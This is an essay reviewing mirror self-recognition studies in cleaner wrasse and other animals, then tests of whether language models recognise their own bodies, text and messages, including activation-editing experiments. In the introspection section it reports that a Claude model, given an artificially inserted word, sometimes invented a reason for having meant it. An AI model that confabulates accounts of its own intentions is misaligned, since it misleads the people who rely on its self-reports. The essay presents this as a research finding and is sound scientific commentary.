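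De Waal had two main objections. The first was that the injection might have irritated the fish, so that they felt the mark as well as saw it. Rhesus macaques usually fail the mark test, but *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala and colleagues, 2010) describes macaques that used a mirror to groom around implants in their heads. A similar sensation on the skin may have helped them connect the reflection with their own bodies. The second objection was that scraping is a fixed action that many fish perform. A wrasse might scrape itself because it sees what looks like another fish with a parasite, much as people may itch when they see someone scratching.

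Gallup and his colleague James Anderson were stricter, and thought only chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans had convincingly passed the test. They wanted a reasonable number of animals to pass, experiments to rule out other explanations, and repeated studies, preferably by different laboratories. Their demand for repetition is sensible, since a later attempt to reproduce a well-known success in magpies found no evidence of self-recognition.

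### Six experiments with cleaner wrasse

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) tried to answer these critics in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. New experimenters first repeated the original test with eight fish that had spent a week with a mirror. No fish scraped its throat before the marking, after a transparent injection, or when it had a brown mark but a sheet covered the mirror. Once the researchers uncovered the mirror, all eight scraped their throats, about 2.3 times an hour. They scraped the rest of their bodies equally often in every condition, so they had not just become restless.

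In the second experiment, six more fish received blue, green and brown marks, one at a time. None scraped a blue or green mark, but all six scraped the brown one when they had a mirror. Each mark used the same material in the same place, so feeling an injection and seeing a mark were not enough to produce scraping. The brown mark always came last, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the fish in the first experiment scraped brown marks without receiving the other colours. If the researchers had used only blue marks, they would have concluded that cleaner wrasse cannot recognise themselves.

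These two experiments brought the number of successful fish to 14 out of 14. The other four tested rival explanations.

To find out what a wrasse does when it feels something in its throat, the researchers injected six fish about 3 millimetres deep instead of less than 1. These deeper marks were barely visible, and the fish scraped their throats about as often without a mirror (2.5 times an hour) as with one (2.75). Fish with shallow marks never scraped their throats without a mirror, so the shallow marks probably didn't hurt or itch. This does not rule out a fainter sensation that matters only when the fish also sees a parasite, which is closer to what de Waal had proposed.

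The marked-neighbour experiment tested whether seeing a parasite on any fish leads to scraping. The researchers marked six fish that had already passed the mirror test and let them see each other in pairs through glass. None scraped its throat in two hours. This is good but not quite conclusive evidence against the idea that the fish were responding to another fish's parasite, because a neighbour may show its throat less often than a reflection, which rises whenever the fish does.

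The moved-mirror experiment came from earlier work on rhesus macaques. Two macaques that had grown used to a mirror became aggressive again when someone moved it to another side of the cage, so they seemed only to have learned to ignore a monkey in one place. Researchers put six wrasse in a new tank with a mirror at one end and, three days later, at the other. The wrasse did not attack their reflection at either end, so they had not merely got used to a rival in one place. But Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that the wrasse might have got used to one particular fish wherever it appeared.

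### Fish that had never used a mirror

The result hardest to reconcile with Gallup's reasoning came from nine marked fish with no experience of mirrors. His reasoning implies that they should not have scraped, but five did within two hours. These five scraped less often than experienced fish (0.8 times an hour compared with 2.4), and the naive fish tended to start later (after 82 minutes on average compared with 40).

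This could mean that scraping does not depend on self-recognition, or that wrasse can learn what a mirror shows within an hour or two. Kohda and colleagues accept that the result could support either side. The chimpanzee evidence helps little because it comes from two animals that had only 30 minutes with the mirror. A test that short would probably have missed much of the scraping in the fish.

Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, watched another nine naive fish more closely. Seven began by attacking the reflection. After a calmer period, all nine approached it and leaned towards it or lined themselves up with it. The researchers interpret these movements as contingency testing. Six fish scraped their throats within two hours, always after these movements had stopped. The fastest did so about half an hour after first seeing the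 mirror. Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must already have had a sense of self, because associative learning would have taken longer.

The order of events fits self-recognition, but the speed is weak evidence that the fish already had a sense of self, because half an hour gives a fish many chances to learn that the reflection copies its movements. All nine fish also had brown marks, so the study lacked the comparison group that Kohda's team had said in 2022 it needed: unmarked fish new to mirrors.

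In earlier studies, the researchers interpreted the fish's rapid dashes on about the third to fifth day as contingency testing. Sogawa and colleagues now think that the fish recognise themselves by then and are exploring how the mirror works. Three fish lifted pieces of shrimp, dropped them near the mirror and followed them down. This looks like curiosity about reflections, but the changed interpretation of the dashes is a reason to be cautious about inferring a fish's intentions from its movements.

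### Recognising a photograph

An animal could pass the mirror test by noticing that the reflection moves as it does, without knowing what it looks like. A photograph does not move, so an animal cannot recognise itself in one this way. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, tested ten wrasse with photographs of themselves and of strangers, and with edited pictures that combined the face of one with the body of the other.

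| Photograph | Attacks in 5 minutes, before any mirror | Attacks in 5 minutes, after passing the mark test |
|---|---|---|
| Own face and body | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| Stranger's face and body | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Own face on a stranger's body | Not tested | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face on own body | Not tested | 19.0 |

The fish had evidently learned their own faces from the mirror, but many fish also recognise familiar individuals by their faces. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* (Kohda, Sogawa and Sowersby, 2024) describes cichlids that can tell a neighbour's face from a stranger's in under half a second. A wrasse might therefore stop attacking a photograph of itself because it has learned to take the face for a harmless companion's.

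To test this, the researchers used the fact that territorial fish tolerate a neighbour that stays in its place but attack one that disappears and comes back. After a day's absence, eight wrasse attacked a photograph with a neighbour's face 9.1 times in five minutes, a stranger's 17.5 times and their own 1.5 times. However, the fish had lived beside the neighbour for four days and had been looking at their reflections for months, so they may have attacked their own faces less simply because those faces were more familiar.

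The last experiment is harder to explain by familiarity. Eight unmarked fish that had spent a week with a mirror saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added to the throat. Six scraped their own throats within an hour, although three did so only once. None scraped when they saw an unmarked photograph of themselves or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. Since the fish themselves were unmarked, a combination of sight and touch cannot explain the scraping. They always saw the unmarked photograph a day after the marked one, so order could explain part of the difference between their responses to the two, but the marked photograph of the familiar fish provides a separate control.

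This is the best evidence that wrasse treat an image as information about their own bodies. The moved-mirror experiment and the attacks on photographs are weaker evidence, because a fish could respond the same way just by telling one familiar face from others.

### De Waal's levels of self-awareness

De Waal thinks that the mark test has encouraged people to divide animals too sharply into those with and without self-awareness. In his view every animal needs some sense of self, if only to judge whether a branch will carry its weight, and more complex forms build on this. Animals that fail the mark test also differ in how well they understand mirrors. A robin may go on attacking its reflection in a window, while some monkeys use mirrors to find hidden food. Female capuchins made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with unfamiliar monkeys, so they did not treat the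 reflection as a stranger, even if they did not recognise themselves. In 2019 de Waal placed the wrasse at about the level of monkeys, below apes.

Kohda and colleagues objected in 2025 to the idea that self-awareness comes in levels, because it would mean that a small-brained fish has reached a higher level than most mammals and birds, which they find hard to explain. They suspect that most failures of the mirror test are false negatives, and suggest that an early ancestor shared by fish and land vertebrates already had a mental representation of itself. They also think that animals that can use a mirror as a tool probably recognised themselves in it first.

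The wrasse's indifference to blue marks is a strong reason to retest other species with marks they care about, but much weaker evidence that those species would pass. The marmosets that tried to eat chocolate off the mirror had used mirrors to find food, so an animal can apparently use a mirror without recognising itself in it, as Kohda and colleagues concede. A fish that does well on one task also fits De Waal's levels, provided that nobody treats that task as a measure of self-awareness as a whole.

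Whether cleaner wrasse recognise themselves remains unsettled. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the species with evidence of self-recognition, but only "to some extent". In the same study, two whales were given mark tests, and one whale passed one test.

### Scent instead of sight

Dogs fail the mirror test, but they rely heavily on smell. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* (Lei, 2023) describes an "olfactory mirror" test that Alexandra Horowitz reported in 2017. Dogs spent longer sniffing their own scent when another odour had been added to it. De Waal notes that they were also more interested in the altered scent than in the added odour alone, so they were not just attracted to a new smell.

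Freiburger, Miller and Skinner (2024), in *Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake*, tested Eastern garter snakes and ball pythons with more controls. They wiped each snake's belly with a damp cotton pad and added olive oil to some pads as a mark. A snake then spent 20 minutes in an arena with one pad at each end. The researchers counted long tongue flicks, where the tongue waves at least four times before the snake pulls it back in. Snakes use their tongues to collect chemical signals, and garter snakes make longer flicks when exploring.

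Each Bayes factor in the table is how many times better the results for that comparison fit a difference in long tongue flicks than no difference. Values around 1 or below are no evidence of a difference.

| Pads | Garter snakes | Ball pythons |
|---|---|---|
| Own scent with oil, and own scent alone | 875 | 0.24 |
| Own scent with oil, and oil alone | 354 | 0.38 |
| Own scent with oil, and a familiar snake's scent with oil | 156 | 0.24 |
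| Familiar snake's scent with oil, and that scent alone | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Own scent, and a familiar snake's scent | 2.02 | 0.75 |

In the first three comparisons, the garter snakes explored their own altered scent more, so they were not just interested in oil or in any snake scent containing it. The effect did not appear in short tongue flicks or in time spent near each pad, but the first three values are too large to dismiss as the result of a lucky choice of measure.

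The pythons may not have been able to tell the scents apart, or may not have cared. Garter snakes gather in groups and move around to find food, so they often cross their own trails and those of other snakes. Ball pythons are less social and ambush their prey. Freiburger and colleagues suggest that recognising their own scent may therefore be less useful to ball pythons, but they compared only two species, and many other differences between the two could explain the result.

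Gallup and Anderson object that an animal may be so used to its own scent that any change attracts its attention. Freiburger and colleagues reply that the garter snakes had not become used to either altered scent, yet preferred their own. This reply is not fully convincing, because a snake's own scent is probably the most familiar scent it knows, so it may notice a change in that scent more easily than a change in another snake's. The same problem affected the wrasse and their neighbours' photographs. A better control would be an altered scent that had surrounded the snake for as long as its own.

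Gallup and Anderson also argue that an animal that recognises its altered scent should examine its own body. Freiburger and colleagues answer that sniffing the pad makes more sense if the animal wants to identify the change, especially if it cannot remove it. A snake might reasonably do this, but then it passes the scent test by inspecting the marked pad and ignoring its own body, while a wrasse fails the mirror test if it inspects the marked reflection and ignores its own throat.

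Freiburger and colleagues think that the mirror and scent tests both measure whether an animal can extend its sense of self to something outside its body, but that the mirror test also requires the animal to learn how reflections work. The scent test removes that extra demand, but it also removes the step in which the animal uses the signal to find something on itself. That step is the main reason to say that a chimpanzee or a wrasse recognises its own image. The dog and snake experiments therefore support only the claim that these animals tell their own signals from others', and the question of familiarity leaves some doubt even about that. *Geckos differentiate self from other using both skin and faecal chemicals* (Szabo and Ringler, 2023) provides the same kind of evidence for geckos.

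### From an image to a concept

Gallup later argued that an animal that recognises itself in a mirror can also think about its past and future, attribute mental states to others and reflect on death. Evidence from people does not support such a close connection. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass standard tests of understanding other people's beliefs, and some adults lose the ability to recognise their reflections after brain damage but still understand other people's beliefs.

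Kohda's team makes a more limited claim, that wrasse have "private self-awareness" because they have a mental image of their own faces. According to Scientific American, the psychologist Alain Morin, whose classification of self-awareness the team uses, disagrees that mark tests can reveal this. His doubts seem justified, because if a cichlid can remember its neighbour's face without a concept of its neighbour as a thinking individual, a wrasse can presumably remember its own face without a concept of itself. The scraping shows that the wrasse connects that face with its own throat, which is remarkable in a fish, but it could do so without thinking about who it is.

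De Waal suggests looking for animals that care how they appear to others. Suma, an orangutan in a German zoo, used to put lettuce leaves on her head while watching herself in a mirror. Unlike a wrasse with a parasite, she had nothing to remove. But this is one orangutan's habit, not a controlled experiment, and she may have enjoyed the sight without thinking about what others saw.

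## Self-other distinction in language models: knowing which words are their own

A language model has no physical body or scent to recognise, so researchers testing whether it can tell itself from others first have to decide what should count as its own. Some have given models a simulated body and put it in front of a mirror, as in the animal mark test. Others have asked models to identify text they wrote, or to tell their own messages in a conversation from everyone else's.

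### A body in a simulated mirror

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put eight image-reading models in control of a body in a simulated room. Each model saw from the body's position but could not see the body itself. It had to go to the cube that matched the body's colour, which it could learn only from an unlabelled mirror. In other conditions, the researchers removed the mirror, gave the model a false statement about its colour, added other agents, or partly hid the reflection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

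| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Mirror and false statement | Mirror and other agents | Partly hidden reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 |

Claude scored highest with the mirror, but it was also right about half the time without one. It could not see its colour anywhere in those trials, so it must have been guessing or using some accidental pattern. The mirror added nearly 40 percentage points to Claude's score and 57 to Qwen's, so Qwen's lower score is better evidence that a model used its reflection.

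The false statement cut Claude's score to 14%, although the mirror came into view in every attempt. Claude may have failed to recognise itself, or it may have relied on the prompt rather than on what it saw, as a model trained to follow instructions might. The reported margins of error imply only 21 attempts per condition, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Gallup's procedure by having 18 models move a hand, one step at a time, to a mark on the model's simulated body, visible in a mirror. The most helpful prompt mentioned the mirror and explained how to reason about it, while the least helpful mentioned neither the mirror nor that the mark was on the model's own body. Across all levels of help, people succeeded every time, the most successful model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) 17% of the time, and random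 moves 1.5% of the time.

These scores are weak evidence about self-recognition, because the models did far worse than people even when the prompt explained the mirror. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average over several measures, moved the hand closer to the mark on 59% of its steps, compared with 49% for random moves and 87% for people. Poor steering probably caused much of this gap, as in the simulated arena, and trials with the mark in plain view would show how much.

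Gallup's result was interesting partly because his chimpanzees had lived in their bodies all their lives and nobody told them to touch the paint. In both of these tests, by contrast, the models received a body and a goal for a single task, and they may have learned about mirrors in training, as Ziliotto and colleagues acknowledge.

### Picking out its own writing

Two groups reached different conclusions in 2024 about whether models recognise text they wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed a model two summaries of a news article and asked which one was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from a person or from one of two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. When it saw only one summary at a time, it did worse and rarely identified any as its own, even those it had written. After training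 on 500 examples, the two weaker models were right more than 90% of the time.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, based a test on the security questions that banks ask. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognise their own answers. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each tried to pick out its own answers. The researchers found no consistent self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answers over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer was better instead of which was their own.

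The models therefore seem to have been choosing the best answer. This habit makes a strong model appear to recognise its own writing and a weak one appear unable to. It could explain part of GPT-4's success, since GPT-4 was the strongest model in its test and the weaker ones had trouble telling their own summaries from those of stronger models.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model judged 2,000 texts, 200 of which it had written. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82% of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500. They would have scored 90% by always saying no. When asked to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, and chance was 10%.

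The yes-or-no scores are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. Suppose a tenth of the texts in a test are a model's own, and the model labels 60% of those and 20% of other models' texts as its own. It can evidently tell them apart to some extent, but its accuracy is only 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%, lower than the 90% it would get by always answering "no".

The naming test is more convincing, but it also requires a model to have learned its own name and to treat it as a plausible answer. On the longer texts, the models guessed a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though these had written only 40% of the texts. In one case GPT-5 rejected its own name on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released yet, apparently because its training text predated the name.

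*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recognition as a model's ability to recognise its own traces without any memory of the context, so even a perfect score would not show that a model remembers writing anything. People scored 100% in a trial of the human version of the task, presumably because they could remember what they had written. A model that no longer has the original conversation must judge from the text whether it wrote it, much as a literary scholar identifies the author of an anonymous work.

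Experiments by G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, support this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people. But it gave about the same probability for summaries written by the version of Llama from before chat training as for its own. When G. told Llama to write as a pirate, and later showed it the result without that instruction, the probability fell to 0.05.

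Llama was wrong about who wrote the pirate text, though it correctly judged that the text did not sound like its usual writing. Its answers depended on whether a text resembled what it would normally write.

### The same message under three labels

Within a single conversation, a chat model has a record of what it has said. It receives the conversation as one long text, with markers that label each message as coming from the user, the system or the assistant. System messages are standing instructions, usually from a developer, and the assistant is the model's own role.

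Li, Li and colleagues used these labels in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (October 2026). They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in three conversations, once under each label. The wording was the same each time, so a model could treat the versions differently only because of the label and any formatting that came with it. The model had not written any of the descriptions, so it could not use style to recognise its own words.

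The researchers first looked for an internal mark of the model's own role in 25 models with downloadable weights. They measured how far apart the three versions of a message were in the network's internal activity, and calculated

ratio for the assistant version = distance between user and system / average distance from assistant to the other two

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, this ratio is 2/8 = 0.25 for the assistant version and 8/5 = 1.6 for each of the others. The version farthest from the other two has the smallest ratio. A model had the mark if, at some layer after the first third of the network, the assistant version had the smallest ratio for at least 80% of the 75 test texts. Thirteen models met this standard.

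The standard is fairly easy to meet, because one of the three versions has to stand furthest apart, and since the labels never change, it may be the same one for nearly every text. A second measure makes the mark more convincing. The researchers compared the models' predictions for each next token of the message with a user label and with an assistant label. They also changed one ordinary word in a sentence before a user's message, such as "hospital" to "school". In models that recognised their own messages, changing the word typically had only 8% as much effect on the predictions as changing the label, compared with 81% in models with neither the mark nor recognition.

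The researchers tested recognition by asking each model whether the model, the user or the system had written the message. Seven models answered "you" (meaning the model) clearly more often for assistant messages than for the others. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, did so with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. Six models had the mark but did not recognise their messages, and 12 had neither.

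No model recognised its messages without having the mark. If the two were unrelated, the probability that all seven would be among the 13 marked models is

(13 choose 7) / (25 choose 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are Qwen3.8 models and two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so the true probability is likely higher.

The order of the conversation also affected the results. In the main test, the message came first, where an assistant would not normally speak. Gemma-4-31B showed neither the mark nor recognition in that test, but it recognised its messages when they came after a user's request. As with the wrasse that ignored blue marks, failure in one version of the test was a poor guide to the subject's abilities.

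### Removing the mark

A mark could accompany recognition without causing it, so Li and colleagues edited the mark in six of the seven models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions, out of thousands, in which the assistant and user versions of a message differed most. They then replaced the assistant message's values in only those directions with the values from the user version.

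After this edit, the models hardly ever claimed the message as their own. They still reported the last number in it and multiplied two-digit numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edit had not generally damaged their ability to read or calculate. Editing eight random directions had less effect. The reverse edit, which gave a user's message the assistant's values, made every model more likely to claim that message, though only slightly in one.

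The researchers chose the directions that best distinguished the two versions, so the edit made the network's representation of an assistant message resemble that of a user message. We would therefore expect the model to stop identifying the message as its own. The more informative findings are that only a few directions carry the difference, and that changing them leaves the content intact.

A model might also use this mark only to answer questions about authorship. To test this, the researchers devised a number-guessing game in which the model is never asked who wrote anything. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer announces that they are the setter. If the message has the assistant label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it has the user label, the model should guess a number. The researchers used two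 versions of the instructions, and analysed only games in which the unedited model played the right role and could answer a simple control question.

| Model | Claimed assistant message | Claimed user message | Claimed assistant message after edit | Drop in games played as setter after edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 80% | 4% | 4% | 0 and 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 97% | 0% | 1% | 41 and 4 |
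| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 1% | 53 and 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 3% | 100 (one version only) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 0% | 8 and 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 0% | Did not qualify |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 7% | Did not qualify |

The game is closer to an animal test than the direct question is, because the model has to act on the difference instead of describing it. In gpt-oss-120b, the edit reversed the model's role in every game, which is strong evidence that it used the same mark for both tasks. But Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning stopped claiming the message as its own and still played setter in every game, so it must have had another way to work out its role.

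Li and colleagues emphasise that no edit changed the role in the wrong direction, and that in every qualifying game either this edit or the reverse one changed it in the right direction. This supports the claim that some models use the mark for more than one purpose, but not that the mark is their only source of information. The table also shows that the standard for recognition was generous, since EXAONE claimed only about a quarter of the messages in its own role.

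Formatting is another possible explanation. In Qwen3.8-27B, earlier assistant messages normally include an empty space for reasoning, which user messages lack. With reasoning off, the probability that the model would claim its own message fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when the researchers removed this space. It had evidently relied on the space much more than on the word "assistant". With reasoning on, it still claimed 63% of its messages. Hiding the extra formatting made little difference to gpt-oss-120b, which claimed 94% of its messages instead of 97%.

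The researchers reject formatting as a general explanation partly because two models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have the mark without any extra formatting. But neither model recognised its own messages, so the gpt-oss results are better evidence against that explanation.

Nobody yet knows how the mark develops. Qwen3.8-27B has it, but two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not, so training must matter. Li and colleagues suspect that models acquire it when developers train them as agents, which have to distinguish their own actions from user messages and tool outputs.

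### Words the model did not intend

The role test checks whether a model uses the labels in its record, not whether the record is right. A person can tell which emails they sent from the sender's name, but may also notice a message in their name that they never meant to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do something similar.

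Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". The inserted word had the assistant label, so the model could not use the label to tell that the word wasn't its own. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually replied that the word was an accident.

The model could have concluded that it hadn't intended "bread" just by rereading the conversation and noticing that the word was odd. To test this, Lindsey added the activity pattern for "bread" to the network while it was processing the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the inserted word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 combinations of sentences and words, the effect depended on adding the pattern for the matching word before the inserted answer. Adding it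 afterwards, during the question about intention, did not work.

The text was the same with or without the added pattern, so the model must have drawn on its own earlier activity, which remains available to it as the conversation continues, as well as the text. This is good evidence that its answer depended on something like what it had been about to say. However, the pattern may instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, making "bread" seem a natural response. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but this rules out only a more basic misreading.

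G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related ability in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone else had begun the answer. Llama usually said yes. When they replaced its stored activity for the original request with activity from a request to describe haggis, it usually said no. The four other topics they tested this way gave the same result. The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer, so Llama apparently compared the answer with the original request only when asked whether someone else had begun it.

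These abilities are highly unreliable, as Lindsey says, and the invented reasons for saying "bread" show why a model's account of its intentions shouldn't be taken at face value.

### Which test suits a language model best?

The role test requires the fewest irrelevant abilities. A model doesn't need to steer a body, know its own name or recognise its style, and it already has to tell its own messages from other people's in ordinary use. The number-guessing game also tests whether the model can act on the difference. But a model could pass by learning that the assistant label means "you", so passing is weak evidence that it can recognise words it produced.

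A stronger test would vary the label and the true author separately. G. and Lindsey did this with a different measure. They had Llama 3.1 70B read replies written by itself and by four other models, with an assistant label, a user label or no label, and measured how uncertain it was about each next token. It was less uncertain when the text was its own, and also when the text had the assistant label. Before chat training, its uncertainty was almost the same for its own text as for other models'. But being less uncertain about a text is not the same as recognising it, and Llama's reports about inserted openings relied on a different internal mechanism. Researchers could use the same combinations of label and author in the guessing game to find out which determines the role a model takes.

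None of these tests settles what a language model's self would be. The same model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and Davidson and colleagues imagine two sides in a legal dispute consulting copies of it. A model that keeps track of its own messages in one conversation might treat a copy's messages as its own, as a stranger's or as neither. The role test covers only the first of the abilities distinguished for animals, which is telling one's own signals from those of others.

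Li and colleagues do not address experience because there is no accepted way to test for it from the outside, and Lindsey makes no claim about it either. Li and colleagues compare the internal mark to the way a cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps. Biologists can work out how the cricket does this without learning whether it feels anything.
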